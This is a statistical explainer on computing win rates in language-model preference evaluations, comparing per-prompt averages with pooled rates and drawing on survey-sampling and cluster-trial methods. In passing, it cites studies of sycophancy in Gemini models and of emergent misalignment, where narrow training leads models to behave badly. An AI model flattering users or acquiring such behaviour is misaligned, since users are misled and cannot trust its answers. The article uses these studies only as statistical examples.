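# Choosing the aggregation level for win rates in preference-based evaluation

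## Win rates and judgments grouped by prompt

Preference-based evaluation compares language models by giving two of them the same prompt, such as a question or a request for a story. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads both answers and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Developers rely on this method because much of what people ask chatbots for has no single correct answer, and researchers use it to compare alignment methods, which train models to act as people intend.

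Two common ways to compute a win rate are to average the win rates of individual prompts and to pool all the verdicts into a single count. When some prompts have more verdicts than others, the two can give different results and even rank two alignment methods in opposite orders.

There is also a theoretical case for using this number. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) considers comparison data consisting only of an input, two candidate outputs, and a label of 0 or 1 marking the preferred output. It proves that only forms of win rate satisfy two consistency conditions on how an evaluation treats such data.

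### From verdicts to a score

Cohere, an AI company, describes a typical evaluation with human judges in its technical report on a model for business use, Cohere's *Command A* (2025). Annotators wrote most of the prompts from scratch, to lower the risk that a competing model had already met them in training. The company pruned the collection to about 800: 350 general prompts, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code. For each task an annotator sees one prompt and two answers, in shuffled order so that neither model gains from coming first. The annotator scores each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), can mark common failures, and then states a preference on a five-step scale that runs from one answer being much better, through a tie, to the other being much better. Cohere merges strong and slight preferences into plain wins and losses, and computes each model's win rate against a fixed competitor:

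$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

If a tie counts as half a win, a model with 380 wins, 60 ties and 360 losses would score (380 + 30)/800, or 51.25%. Command A scored 50.4% against GPT-4o on general prompts, 51.4% on reasoning and 46.8% on code. When scores are this close to 50%, a calculation method that shifts them by a point or two can change which model appears to be ahead.

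A judgment is a single verdict, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. The reference model is the fixed opponent.

The judge can also be a model. Yorke (2026) ran the benchmark Arena-Hard v2.0 in *Behind Aggregate Scores* with 500 prompts, OpenAI's o3-mini as the reference model and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge reads each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and each time gives one of five labels much like Cohere's. Each prompt therefore has two judgments. If the judge gives a tie in one order and a slight win for the candidate in the other, the prompt's score on the 1, 0 and one-half scheme is 0.75, the average of the two judgments' scores.

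Counting a tie as half a point is a convention, and the choice affects the results. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recomputes results from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, with ties dropped, split, or all counted against the first model. For closely matched models (the 10th percentile of model pairs), the margin of preference is 0.133 when ties are dropped, 0.105 when they are split, and 0.093 when they count against the first model. The number of judgments needed for a 90% chance of detecting that margin rises from 186 to 300 to 385. Dropping ties also leaves fewer judgments on the prompts where the judges saw little difference.

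Some votes fit none of the three scores. The live arena in *RSI Arena* (2026) ran for four days, at a conference in San Francisco and online. Visitors typed their own question, read two anonymous answers and voted for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The organisers kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes after checks for noise. These included 1,003 decisive votes, 159 ties and 129 votes for "both are bad", which an analyst has to either count as ties or leave out.

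### The two summaries

Suppose method A meets the reference model on $n$ prompts. Write $m_i$ for the judgment count, the number of judgments collected on prompt $i$, and $y_{ij}$ for the score of the $j$-th of those judgments. The prompt win rate is the share that A wins on that prompt:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} y_{ij}$$

The per-prompt average is the mean of these shares, so every prompt counts equally:

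$$\text{per-prompt average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The pooled rate divides all wins by all judgments, so every judgment counts equally. Since $m_i p_i$ is the number of wins on prompt $i$ (with each tie adding half a win), it comes to

$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i}$$

If every prompt has the same count $m$, the numerator becomes $m\sum p_i$ and the denominator becomes $nm$. The $m$ cancels, leaving the per-prompt average.

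Cohere's formula is written as a pooled rate, using total wins, ties and losses. If one annotator handles each prompt, every $m_i$ is 1 and the pooled rate equals the per-prompt average. The two are also equal for Arena-Hard if both readings of every prompt yield a verdict. Many evaluations don't require a choice between them, at least in principle.

### Where unequal counts come from

Different users sometimes submit the same prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. If forty users ask the same question, an analyst must decide whether to count it as one prompt with forty judgments or forty prompts with one judgment each. Often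 this decision has been made before outside analysts get the data. Chatbot Arena, for example, de-duplicates the data it releases, which hides the original counts.

Annotation rules can produce the same imbalance deliberately. For *HelpSteer2*, a data set of rated answers, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave each sample to three annotators and recruited two more whenever the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Samples received 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about one in five received the extra pair. A higher count therefore indicates that the first three annotators disagreed. The team then kept only the three annotations that agreed most, which made the counts equal again but discarded dissenting ratings. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same trimming rule in the successor data set, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which collected three to five direct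 preferences between two answers for each sample. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of simulated questioning by judges in court, instead reduces the verdicts of several annotators on a sample to one label and treats opposing preferences as a tie.

Model judges sometimes return no readable verdict. In Yorke's main experiment, 16,996 of 17,000 calls produced one. In an earlier run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, 18 outputs contained no readable label; some had hit the length limit and others ended in hundreds of thousands of blank characters. Yorke treats such a verdict as missing and drops the whole prompt from every comparison that involves that setup, which left 485 of 500 prompts for Gemini. Keeping the surviving verdict would have left those prompts with one judgment where others had two. Dropping the prompt keeps the number of judgments per prompt equal but changes which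 prompts the win rate covers.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges react to rewording, counts a malformed verdict as disagreement because the judge completed a response, but excludes refusals because no judgment took place. Since these exclusions leave different judges with different items, the benchmark also repeats each comparison on the items that every judge answered.

A scoring rule can make the counts per prompt unequal after judging. Arena-Hard's rule, unlike Yorke's, counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as one win. If the denominator includes the extra wins, a prompt with strong preferences carries up to three times the weight of a prompt with slight ones.

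A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators often sample several answers per prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared two models using either one or two answers from each. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that pick up broadly bad behaviour from narrow training, one prompt can contribute two or three rows of data. The study averages within each prompt first and always uses the prompt, rather than the single answer, as the unit of analysis.

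Rankings multiply judgments fastest, because a labeler who ranks $K$ answers to one prompt implicitly judges all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so in a pooled count one ranking of nine answers weighs as much as six rankings of four. The 36 pairs also represent far fewer than 36 separate decisions, since a labeler who places X above Y and Y above Z has already placed X above Z.

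When OpenAI's researchers trained a reward model, a model that predicts which answer people will prefer, they found that it overfitted after a single pass if they shuffled all the pairs into one data set. They then kept all pairs from each prompt together and divided the loss by the number of pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that without this division, prompts with more answers would dominate the training signal because they generate more pairs. The team's own evaluation used win rates against a fixed baseline, but a win rate computed from rankings of varying length has the same imbalance.

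### A running example

An evaluation compares Method A with a reference model on eight prompts. Six prompts have a few judgments each, and the other two have fifty each, as could happen if dozens of arena visitors typed the same two questions.

| Prompts | Judgments on each ($m_i$) | Wins for A on each | Prompt win rate ($p_i$) | Total wins | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 24 | 30 |
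| 7 and 8 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 40 | 100 |
| All eight | | | | 64 | 130 |

The per-prompt average is (6 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.40)/8 = 0.70, and the pooled rate is 64/130 = 0.492. A beats the reference model comfortably by the first figure and narrowly loses by the second. Both figures are calculated correctly from the same judgments, so which one to report depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure.

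### Judgments on one prompt resemble each other

All the judgments on one prompt form a cluster, the statistical term for a group of related observations, such as pupils in one school. These judgments usually compare the same two answers. If one answer contains a glaring error, most judges will catch it, so the fiftieth judgment adds little to the first ten.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance in judgments that lies between prompts. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of model judges, uses essentially the same definition. All judges of a given prompt return the same verdict when ρ = 1, while knowing the prompt does not help predict the verdict when ρ = 0.

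The running example is much nearer the lower end. With each prompt counted equally, the total variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The prompt win rates have a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.03, so about 14% of the total variance is between prompts. This estimate is rough and probably somewhat high, because with five judgments per prompt, part of the spread in win rates is due to chance.

Intraclass correlations vary widely across real evaluations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, reused 350 prompts across model versions and settings and collected 8,830 responses. Even with a modest intraclass correlation by prompt of 0.171, the responses carried only about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Repeated verdicts from a single model are far more correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error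 in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate each item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings carried only as much information as one to two independent ones.

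## Deciding what the win rate should average over

Before choosing between the per-prompt average and the pooled rate, an evaluator has to decide exactly which quantity the evaluation should estimate (the estimand).

Let $\pi_i$ be the true win rate on prompt $i$: the share of judgments A would win if evaluators could collect an unlimited number of them. The observed prompt win rate $p_i$ estimates $\pi_i$ from only $m_i$ judgments. Every estimand discussed here is a weighted sum of the true rates:

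$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

$N$ is the number of prompts in the population of interest, which may be the benchmark itself or a larger collection from which the benchmark is a sample. Choosing an estimand means choosing how much weight each prompt gets. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi et al., 2026) defines its target win rate as an average over prompts. In its example, a model wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another, so its win rate with equal weights is 75%. If the first prompt had three times the weight of the second, the win rate would be 82.5%, even though the model would be no better on either prompt.

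### What the weights can represent

An evaluator who wants to know how often A wins on a typical prompt gives each of the $N$ prompts the same weight, $w_i = 1/N$. For a typical user request, the evaluator weights each prompt by its share of requests, $w_i = D_i / \sum_k D_k$, where $D_i$ is the number of times users send prompt $i$. An evaluator can also specify a mix of uses, such as half coding and half letter-writing. Each category $c$ then gets a share $q_c$ of the total weight, split equally among its $N_c$ prompts, so each prompt in the category has weight $w_i = q_c / N_c$.

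Suppose the observed rates in the running example are the true ones. A's win rate averaged over prompts is then 70%. If every judgment came from a separate user request, A's win rate averaged over requests is 49.2%. If prompts 1 to 6 are about coding and prompts 7 and 8 are about letters, A's win rate averaged equally over the two topics is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 60%.

Epidemiologists draw the same distinction. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, distinguish the population of "typical observed members", where each cluster counts equally, from the population of "all observed members", where each member counts equally. In the dental studies they mention, patients with fewer teeth tend to have less healthy teeth, so a tooth from a randomly chosen patient will be in worse condition, on average, than a tooth drawn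 from all the teeth in the study.

### Patients and hospitals

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups of people, such as hospitals or schools, to one treatment or another. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, invent a small trial to show what is at stake. Three clusters have 10 participants each, and the treatment effect there is 5. Three more have 100 participants each, with an effect of 1. Averaging over participants gives

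$$\frac{3 \times 10 \times 5 + 3 \times 100 \times 1}{330} = \frac{450}{330} \approx 1.4$$

and averaging over clusters gives

$$\frac{3 \times 5 + 3 \times 1}{6} = 3$$

The figure that matters depends on the trial's purpose. Kahan and colleagues favour the participant average for a hospital programme that aims to reduce deaths, because it measures the effect on the population of patients. In a programme to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, each doctor is a cluster, and the cluster average may also be of interest because it describes the change in a doctor's habits.

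In model evaluation, a company that wants to know how many of its users would get a better answer is in the same position as the hospital programme. A researcher who wants to know whether an alignment method works across many kinds of task is closer to the antibiotics trial, because a task's popularity does not make it a better test of the method.

For a difference in means in a trial, the participant and cluster averages diverge only if the treatment effect varies with cluster size. Variation in outcomes alone is not enough. Similarly, when comparing two methods, if both do worse on popular prompts by the same amount, averaging over requests instead of prompts lowers both win rates but leaves the gap between them unchanged, as long as both methods use the same weights.

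### Demand, or an accident of data collection

The pooled rate weights each prompt by its judgment count $m_i$, but the win rate on a typical request should weight each prompt by its demand, $D_i$. An analyst who has only the judgments can easily mistake one rate for the other.

Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes*, keep the true size of a cluster apart from the number of members that researchers sample from it. In their example, half the schools in a state are small, with 10 students, and half are big, with 40. A policy has an effect of −2 on every student in a small school and +1 on every student in a big one. The average over schools is −1/2 and the average over students is 2/5, so the policy looks harmful by one standard and helpful by the other. If researchers sample 5 students from each small school and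 10 from each big one, and then pool them, they get

$$\frac{5 \times (-2) + 10 \times 1}{15} = 0$$

which is neither average. With other sample sizes the pooled figure could fall anywhere from about −1.72 to 0.93, well outside the range between the two averages.

Bugni and colleagues identify two designs in which pooling does hit a natural target. If researchers sample the same fraction of every cluster, the pooled figure matches the average over individuals. If they sample the same number from every cluster, it matches the average over clusters. For win rates, the pooled rate describes a typical request when judgment counts are proportional to demand, and a typical prompt when the counts are all equal. Otherwise its weights come from the way the evaluators collected the data. (The distinction makes no difference to the result if neither counts nor demand are associated with win rates, which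 evaluators can test.)

Suppose users send prompts 7 and 8 only twice as often as each of the other six, and the evaluators collected fifty judgments on each of those two because they wanted to study them closely. The win rate on a typical request is then (6 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.40)/10, or 64%. If the evaluators reported the pooled rate of 49.2%, they would be reporting a narrow loss for a method that wins nearly two-thirds of requests.

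### Duplicated prompts

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, a study of 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024, found that duplicate prompts were largely greetings. This weakens what looks like the best case for pooling, where each repeated prompt on a public arena is a real user's message. About 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from anything users had sent on an earlier day.

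According to LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), many first-time users type something like "hello", which over-represents such prompts. To keep greetings from counting in full, the site's operators took the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 in all, and cut each to 25 occurrences. In the running example, the same cap would leave prompts 7 and 8 with 25 judgments and about 10 wins each, and the pooled rate would rise from 49.2% to (24 + 20)/(30 + 50), or 55%.

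Real people sent the greetings, but probably more out of curiosity about the site than because they needed a reply. Pooling therefore requires more than real repeats, because the counts have to track demand in the population the evaluator cares about. The cap is a reasonable fix, but it makes the target harder to describe, since a prompt's weight follows demand only up to 25 occurrences and stays constant after that.

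What people ask for also varies between places and over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Russian prompts rose from 1% of Chatbot Arena's traffic in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while the English share fell from over 80% to nearly 50% by January 2025. Software developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and a released sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Anyone reporting a win rate on typical requests therefore has to specify whose requests they are and what period they come from.

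The paper also includes a simulation in which a model B beats a model D 90% of the time on one type of task and 20% on another. Leaving ties aside, B's overall win rate is above 50% only if the first type makes up more than about 43% of requests. A shift in what people ask can therefore change the winner even if neither model changes.

### Extra annotators

Extra annotators are a clearer case of a count unrelated to demand, since disagreement among annotators doesn't make users send a prompt more often. Suppose evaluators collected preference judgments under the *HelpSteer2* rule for disputed samples, so that one prompt in five had five judgments instead of three. Pooling would give the disputed prompts 5/(4 × 3 + 5), or about 29%, of the total weight. If A wins 80% of judgments on the undisputed prompts and 50% on the disputed ones, its per-prompt average is 74% and its pooled rate is 71%.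 The three-point difference comes entirely from the rule for recruiting extra annotators.

Efficient sampling can skew the counts in the opposite direction. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues choose prompts on which people are likely to have a confident preference, so that they can identify the better model sooner. Their procedure ranks models with roughly 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. If it drew the 90% prompt from their example three times as often as the 60% prompt, a plain pooled rate would approach 0.825 instead of the intended 0.75. They avoid this by using one distribution to define the target and another to select prompts, then correcting for the difference with importance weights.

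Similar accidents happen in trials. Kahan and colleagues note that hospitals with better results may also be better at recruiting patients, which would make cluster size and outcome associated only as an artefact of the trial.

### How papers define the target

Published definitions of the win rate often look more alike than they are. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, combine human verdicts with cheaper ones from models. They define the win rate over prompts drawn uniformly from a set, with a tie worth one half. This is the typical-prompt estimand if each distinct prompt appears in the set once. In their experiments, though, the "ground truth" for a pair of models is the average of all human annotations for that pair, which is a pooled rate. The two rates are equal if each prompt has the same number of annotations, or if the set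 lists a prompt again each time someone sends it. The difference does not undermine the paper's result, because the experiments compare every method against the same pooled rate, but a reader could easily mistake that rate for an average over distinct prompts.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, asks how often one model would beat another "on a random prompt". His formula draws prompts from an unspecified target distribution, and he later refers to "the prompts we care about", so "random" need not mean equal weighting. The evaluator still has to specify the distribution, since a random prompt could be a random benchmark item or a random message from last month's traffic.

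*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition closest to a win rate on a typical request. It models an arena in which each user arrives with a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution, so a prompt that users send twice as often has twice the weight. The platform may use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next, but the quantity being estimated stays the same. A fixed distribution is a strong assumption, given how much the mix of languages in Chatbot Arena has shifted.

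In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) allows the weights to come from deployment logs, a policy or a mix that researchers choose. He tests how much the choice matters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, using accuracy scores for 15 language models. One target weights subjects equally, another weights them by their number of questions, and a third doubles the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. Across the three targets, the top five models' scores change by two to just over three percentage points, but the ranking of all 15 models stays the same.

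This result is only partly reassuring. The leading model beats the runner-up in all 57 subjects, so no choice of subject weights could reverse their order. Hait also describes the three targets as deliberately close to one another. When models are good at different things, the choice of weights can change their ranking.

His study also gives a practical reason to choose the estimand before collecting data. When the target weighted subjects by their number of questions, a procedure that sampled subjects equally needed a median of 33,085 paired evaluations to identify the better of the top two models. Sampling subjects in proportion to their target weights reduced the median to 25,485, which is 23% fewer.

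### Stating the choice

Medical researchers now have guidance on reporting this decision. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, set out what trialists should specify, following a survey of experts and a consensus meeting:

- the population of individuals and clusters
- the treatments
- the outcome
- the handling of events that affect the outcome's meaning or existence, such as a patient's death or a hospital abandoning the treatment
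- the summary measure, including how individuals and clusters are weighted.

One worked example, a blood transfusion trial, weights patients equally, while another, on disinfecting hospital rooms, weights clusters equally. The framework includes no guidance on which weighting to choose.

Before this guidance, trialists rarely stated their choice. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* (Bi, Copas and Kahan, 2026) reviewed 73 trials published between October 2023 and January 2024, none of which described its estimand. In 46 trials (63%), the reviewers could not work out whether the target was an average over individuals or over clusters. They could infer the full estimand in only 15 (21%). Only three trials reported the number of individuals in each cluster, so readers usually could not check whether cluster size was related to outcome. Bugni and colleagues found a similar problem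 when they surveyed the cluster experiments in one economics journal from 2018 to 2022. Most papers did not explicitly discuss which average was the target.

An evaluator could state a win-rate estimand in one sentence: "the share of English-language requests to our service in March 2026 on which a human judge would prefer method A to the reference model, with ties worth one half and every request weighted equally". The evaluator could explain separately how they handle unreadable verdicts.

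### Choosing an estimand

Weighting every prompt equally is the strongest choice when each prompt in a benchmark was written to test something different. The estimand then doesn't depend on how many annotators saw each prompt, so one heavily judged prompt can't decide the result. The main weakness is that the result depends on what counts as one prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of December's prompts that reappeared in January rises from 7.3% to 9% when near-identical wording also counts as a match. Merging near-duplicates changes the list of prompts and therefore the average.

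The best argument for pooling is that it avoids that problem. On a live service where each request receives one judgment, the pooled rate is the share of requests that A wins, and it stays the same however an analyst groups the prompts. It also reflects the experience of users as a whole, including the many who ask the same common questions. But pooling relies on votes being a fair sample of requests. If people vote more readily when one answer is obviously bad, prompts with lopsided results will have too much weight.

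A stated mix is best when the data come from one setting and the decision concerns another, as when a hospital considers a chatbot that developers have tested mostly on programming questions. Stating the mix also lets others see and dispute the value judgment behind it. But an evaluator who picks the mix after seeing the results can often find one that favours a preferred method, so evaluators should publish the weights beforehand. When two purposes matter equally, an evaluator can name two estimands in advance and report both.

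| Purpose | Estimand | Weight on prompt $i$ | What to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare methods across a range of tasks | Win rate on a typical prompt | $1/N$ | Per-prompt average |
| Predict results for a service's users, when counts track their requests | Win rate on a typical request | $D_i/\sum_k D_k$ | Pooled rate |
| Predict results for a service's users, when counts do not track their requests | Win rate on a typical request | $D_i/\sum_k D_k$, from usage logs | Prompt win rates weighted by logged demand |
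| Predict results in a new setting | Win rate under a stated mix of uses | $q_c/N_c$ | Prompt win rates weighted by the mix |
| Describe the votes in one data set | Win rate on a typical judgment | $m_i/\sum_k m_k$ | Pooled rate |

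## Computing the two summaries and their biases

In *Unstratified Populations*, a set of course notes on survey sampling, Cherry distinguishes an average of ratios, such as the per-prompt average, from a ratio of averages, such as the pooled rate. To find a car model's average fuel consumption, a researcher can divide fuel by distance for each car and then average the results. To find how many cigarettes the average smoker smokes, the researcher divides the total number of cigarettes in the sample by the number of smokers, and the number of smokers varies between samples. Likewise, the denominator of the pooled rate depends on which prompts are in the evaluation.

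### The gap between the two summaries

Write $\bar m$ for the mean judgment count and $\bar p$ for the per-prompt average. The covariance between counts and prompt win rates is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(m_i,p_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)(p_i-\bar p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i\,p_i-\bar m\,\bar p$$

Now divide by $\bar m$. Since $n\bar m$ is the total number of judgments, the first term on the right becomes all wins over all judgments, which is the pooled rate, and the second becomes $\bar p$. Therefore

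$$\text{pooled rate}-\text{per-prompt average}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m_i,p_i)}{\bar m}$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any set of judgments, with no assumptions about how the evaluators collected them. In the running example the mean count is 130/8 = 16.25 and the mean number of wins per prompt is 64/8 = 8. The covariance is 8 − 16.25 × 0.70 = −3.375, and −3.375/16.25 = −0.208, which is the difference between 0.492 and 0.70. (Many programs divide by $n-1$ when they compute a covariance. That would give −3.857 here and a gap of −0.237, which is wrong.)

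A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the gap is also

$$\text{correlation of } m_i \text{ and } p_i \;\times\; \frac{\text{SD of } m_i}{\bar m}\;\times\;\text{SD of } p_i$$

The middle factor is the coefficient of variation of the counts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The gap is zero if the counts are all equal, if the win rates are all equal, or if the two are uncorrelated. In the running example, the correlation is −1, the coefficient of variation is 1.20 and the standard deviation of the win rates is 0.173. The correlation is perfect only because the example has two kinds of prompt. A more typical evaluation might have a correlation of −0.3, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the win rates, for a gap of three percentage points. With the same coefficient of variation and standard deviation, the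 gap could be at most ten points.

### Two kinds of bias

Suppose the eight prompts are a random sample from a very large collection with the same mix. Three-quarters of the collection are ordinary prompts, with 5 judgments each and a win rate of 80%, and the rest are popular prompts, with 50 judgments each and a win rate of 40%. The true win rate is then 70% averaged over prompts and 49.2% averaged over judgments.

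An evaluator who wants the second figure but reports the per-prompt average will report a number that is 20.8 points too high on average. Adding prompts makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise but doesn't remove this bias, and the same is true of the opposite mistake.

The pooled rate is biased even when the typical judgment is the right target. About 10% of random samples of eight contain no popular prompts, and their pooled rate is 80%. A sample with the expected two popular prompts gives 49.2%, and one with four gives 43.6%. Drawing none therefore raises the rate by about 31 points, while drawing four lowers it by less than six. Averaged over all possible samples, the pooled rate is 52.8%, which is 3.6 points above its target.

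| Prompts in the sample | Average error of the per-prompt average | Average error of the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +20.8 points | +3.6 points |
| 80 | +20.8 points | +0.25 points |
| 800 | +20.8 points | +0.02 points |

(Both columns measure error against the win rate on a typical judgment, 49.2%.)

The second bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. As Cherry points out, the standard error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bias shrinks faster than the random error. This is unusual, because errors from poor measurement or nonresponse do not shrink as the sample grows. For example, a judge who prefers longer answers will still prefer them after a thousand prompts.

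The ratio bias is zero if the evaluation covers every prompt in the population of interest, as it does when an evaluator cares only about the benchmark itself. Choosing the wrong estimand still causes error in that case.

### How large the ratio bias can be

The pooled rate is a ratio estimator: one random total divided by another. Call it $\hat R$, and let $\bar T$ be the mean number of wins per prompt, so that $\hat R=\bar T/\bar m$. The target is $R=E(\bar T)/E(\bar m)$, where $E$ stands for the average over all possible samples. By the definition of covariance,

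$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat R,\bar m)=E(\hat R\,\bar m)-E(\hat R)\,E(\bar m)=E(\bar T)-E(\hat R)\,E(\bar m)$$

Dividing by $E(\bar m)$ and rearranging gives the exact bias:

$$E(\hat R)-R=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat R,\bar m)}{E(\bar m)}$$

In the example, samples with more popular prompts have a higher mean count and a lower pooled rate, so the covariance is negative (−0.586) and the bias is positive, at 0.586/16.25 = 0.036.

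Evaluators can't observe this covariance, since they have only one sample. But a correlation can't exceed 1 in size, so the covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. It follows that

$$\frac{|\text{bias of }\hat R|}{\text{standard error of }\hat R}\;\le\;\frac{\text{SD of }\bar m}{E(\bar m)}$$

This is the Hartley–Ross bound. The right-hand side is the coefficient of variation of the mean count, which an evaluator can estimate from the judgment counts without looking at who won. Cherry first obtains the bound from two approximations and then shows that it is exact.

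In the running example, the counts have a standard deviation of 20.8 (this time dividing by $n-1$, to estimate the spread in the wider collection). The standard deviation of their mean is 20.8/√8, or 7.4. The ratio 7.4/16.25 is about 0.45, so the pooled rate's bias could be almost half its standard error. With 800 prompts and the same spread of counts, the bound falls to 0.045.

Samplers usually ignore the bias once the bound is below 0.1, a rule that Mussa (1999), in *A New Bias-reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator*, credits to the statistician William Cochran. Cherry shows why with a simulation of 100 confidence intervals at the 95% level, 96 of which covered the true value. When the value was moved by a tenth of a standard error, 95 intervals covered it, but when it was moved by a full standard error, only 80 did. With counts as uneven as those in the running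 example, an evaluation would need about 165 prompts to meet the rule. Most benchmarks have more prompts than that, but the individual categories within them often don't.

When the bound is above 0.1, the bias may still be small, and the evaluator can estimate it directly. One approach is the jackknife, which Shalabh, in *Ratio and Product Methods of Estimation*, describes for groups of observations and which also works with one prompt per group. The evaluator recomputes the pooled rate with each prompt left out in turn. Leaving out an ordinary prompt gives 60/125 = 0.480, and leaving out a popular one gives 44/80 = 0.550, so the eight results average 0.4975. The corrected estimate is

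$$8\times 0.4923-7\times 0.4975=0.456$$

This implies a bias of 0.036, in line with the exact figure. A standard approximation that Cherry gives puts it at 0.028, which is a little low because eight prompts are too few for the approximation to be accurate.

Mussa warns that a small ratio bias becomes a serious problem in a common type of survey, which divides the population into many groups, or strata, and takes a small sample from each. If the biases all have the same sign, adding up $L$ strata multiplies the bias by $L$ but the standard deviation only by $\sqrt{L}$.

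Suppose an evaluator splits a benchmark into 50 topics with eight prompts each, computes a pooled rate for every topic, and averages the 50 rates. If each topic resembles the running example, the average is still 3.6 points too high, but its standard deviation is 1.4 points, compared with about 10 for a single topic. The bias is then about two and a half times the standard deviation. Pooling all 400 prompts at once would reduce the bias to about 0.05 points. Shalabh likewise favours a single combined ratio unless the strata differ considerably, in which case separate ratios can be more precise.

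### Four estimators from survey sampling

Survey samplers often face this problem when they want an average over people but can only sample households or districts, which vary in size. Shalabh's *Cluster Sampling* gives four estimators for this situation. For win rates, the clusters are prompts and the target is the win rate on a typical judgment. Let $\bar M$ be the true mean number of judgments per prompt over the full collection of $N$ prompts.

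The mean of cluster means is the per-prompt average, $\bar p$. Its bias is the negative of the population covariance between cluster size and cluster mean, divided by $\bar M$. This is the identity from the start of this section with its sign reversed.

The second estimator adds up the wins and divides by the number of judgments that $n$ prompts should have on average:

$$\frac{1}{n\bar M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i\,p_i$$

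This estimator is exactly unbiased because its denominator is a known constant, and samplers often call it "the unbiased estimator". Computing it requires the total number of judgments in the collection.

The ratio estimator replaces that known mean with the mean count in the sample, which gives the pooled rate. It is biased, but it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

The last estimator starts from the per-prompt average and adds an estimate of the gap:

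$$\bar p+\frac{N-1}{N\bar M}\,s_{mp},\qquad s_{mp}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)(p_i-\bar p)$$

This is also exactly unbiased and, like the second estimator, requires $\bar M$. Chaudhuri (2019), in *Sample Size in Finite Population Surveys*, gives the same correction for estimating a population total and attributes it to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross.

We can compare the four exactly for samples of eight prompts from the collection described earlier. In the figures below, we treat each prompt's win rate as known, so the only uncertainty is which prompts the sample contains. The last column is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and spread.

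| Estimator | Known total required | Average result | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of cluster means (per-prompt average) | No | 0.700 | 0.061 | 0.217 |
| Unbiased estimator | Yes | 0.492 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Ratio estimator (pooled rate) | No | 0.528 | 0.101 | 0.107 |
| Hartley–Ross type | Yes | 0.492 | 0.151 | 0.151 |

The ratio estimator comes closest to the 0.492 target overall, even though two of the others are unbiased and use extra information. The unbiased estimator can give absurd results. If a sample contains only ordinary prompts, A averages 4 wins per prompt, and the estimate is 4/16.25, or 24.6%, although A won 80% of the judgments on every prompt in the sample. If seven of the eight prompts in the sample are popular, the estimate is 111%.

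*Cluster Sampling* (2025), a lecture for a biostatistics course, gives a real example. The population is 6,194 schools in 757 districts, and the task is to estimate the schools' mean score on an academic performance index. The true mean is 664.7. Half the districts have four schools or fewer, and the largest has 552. A random sample of 38 districts contained 246 schools.

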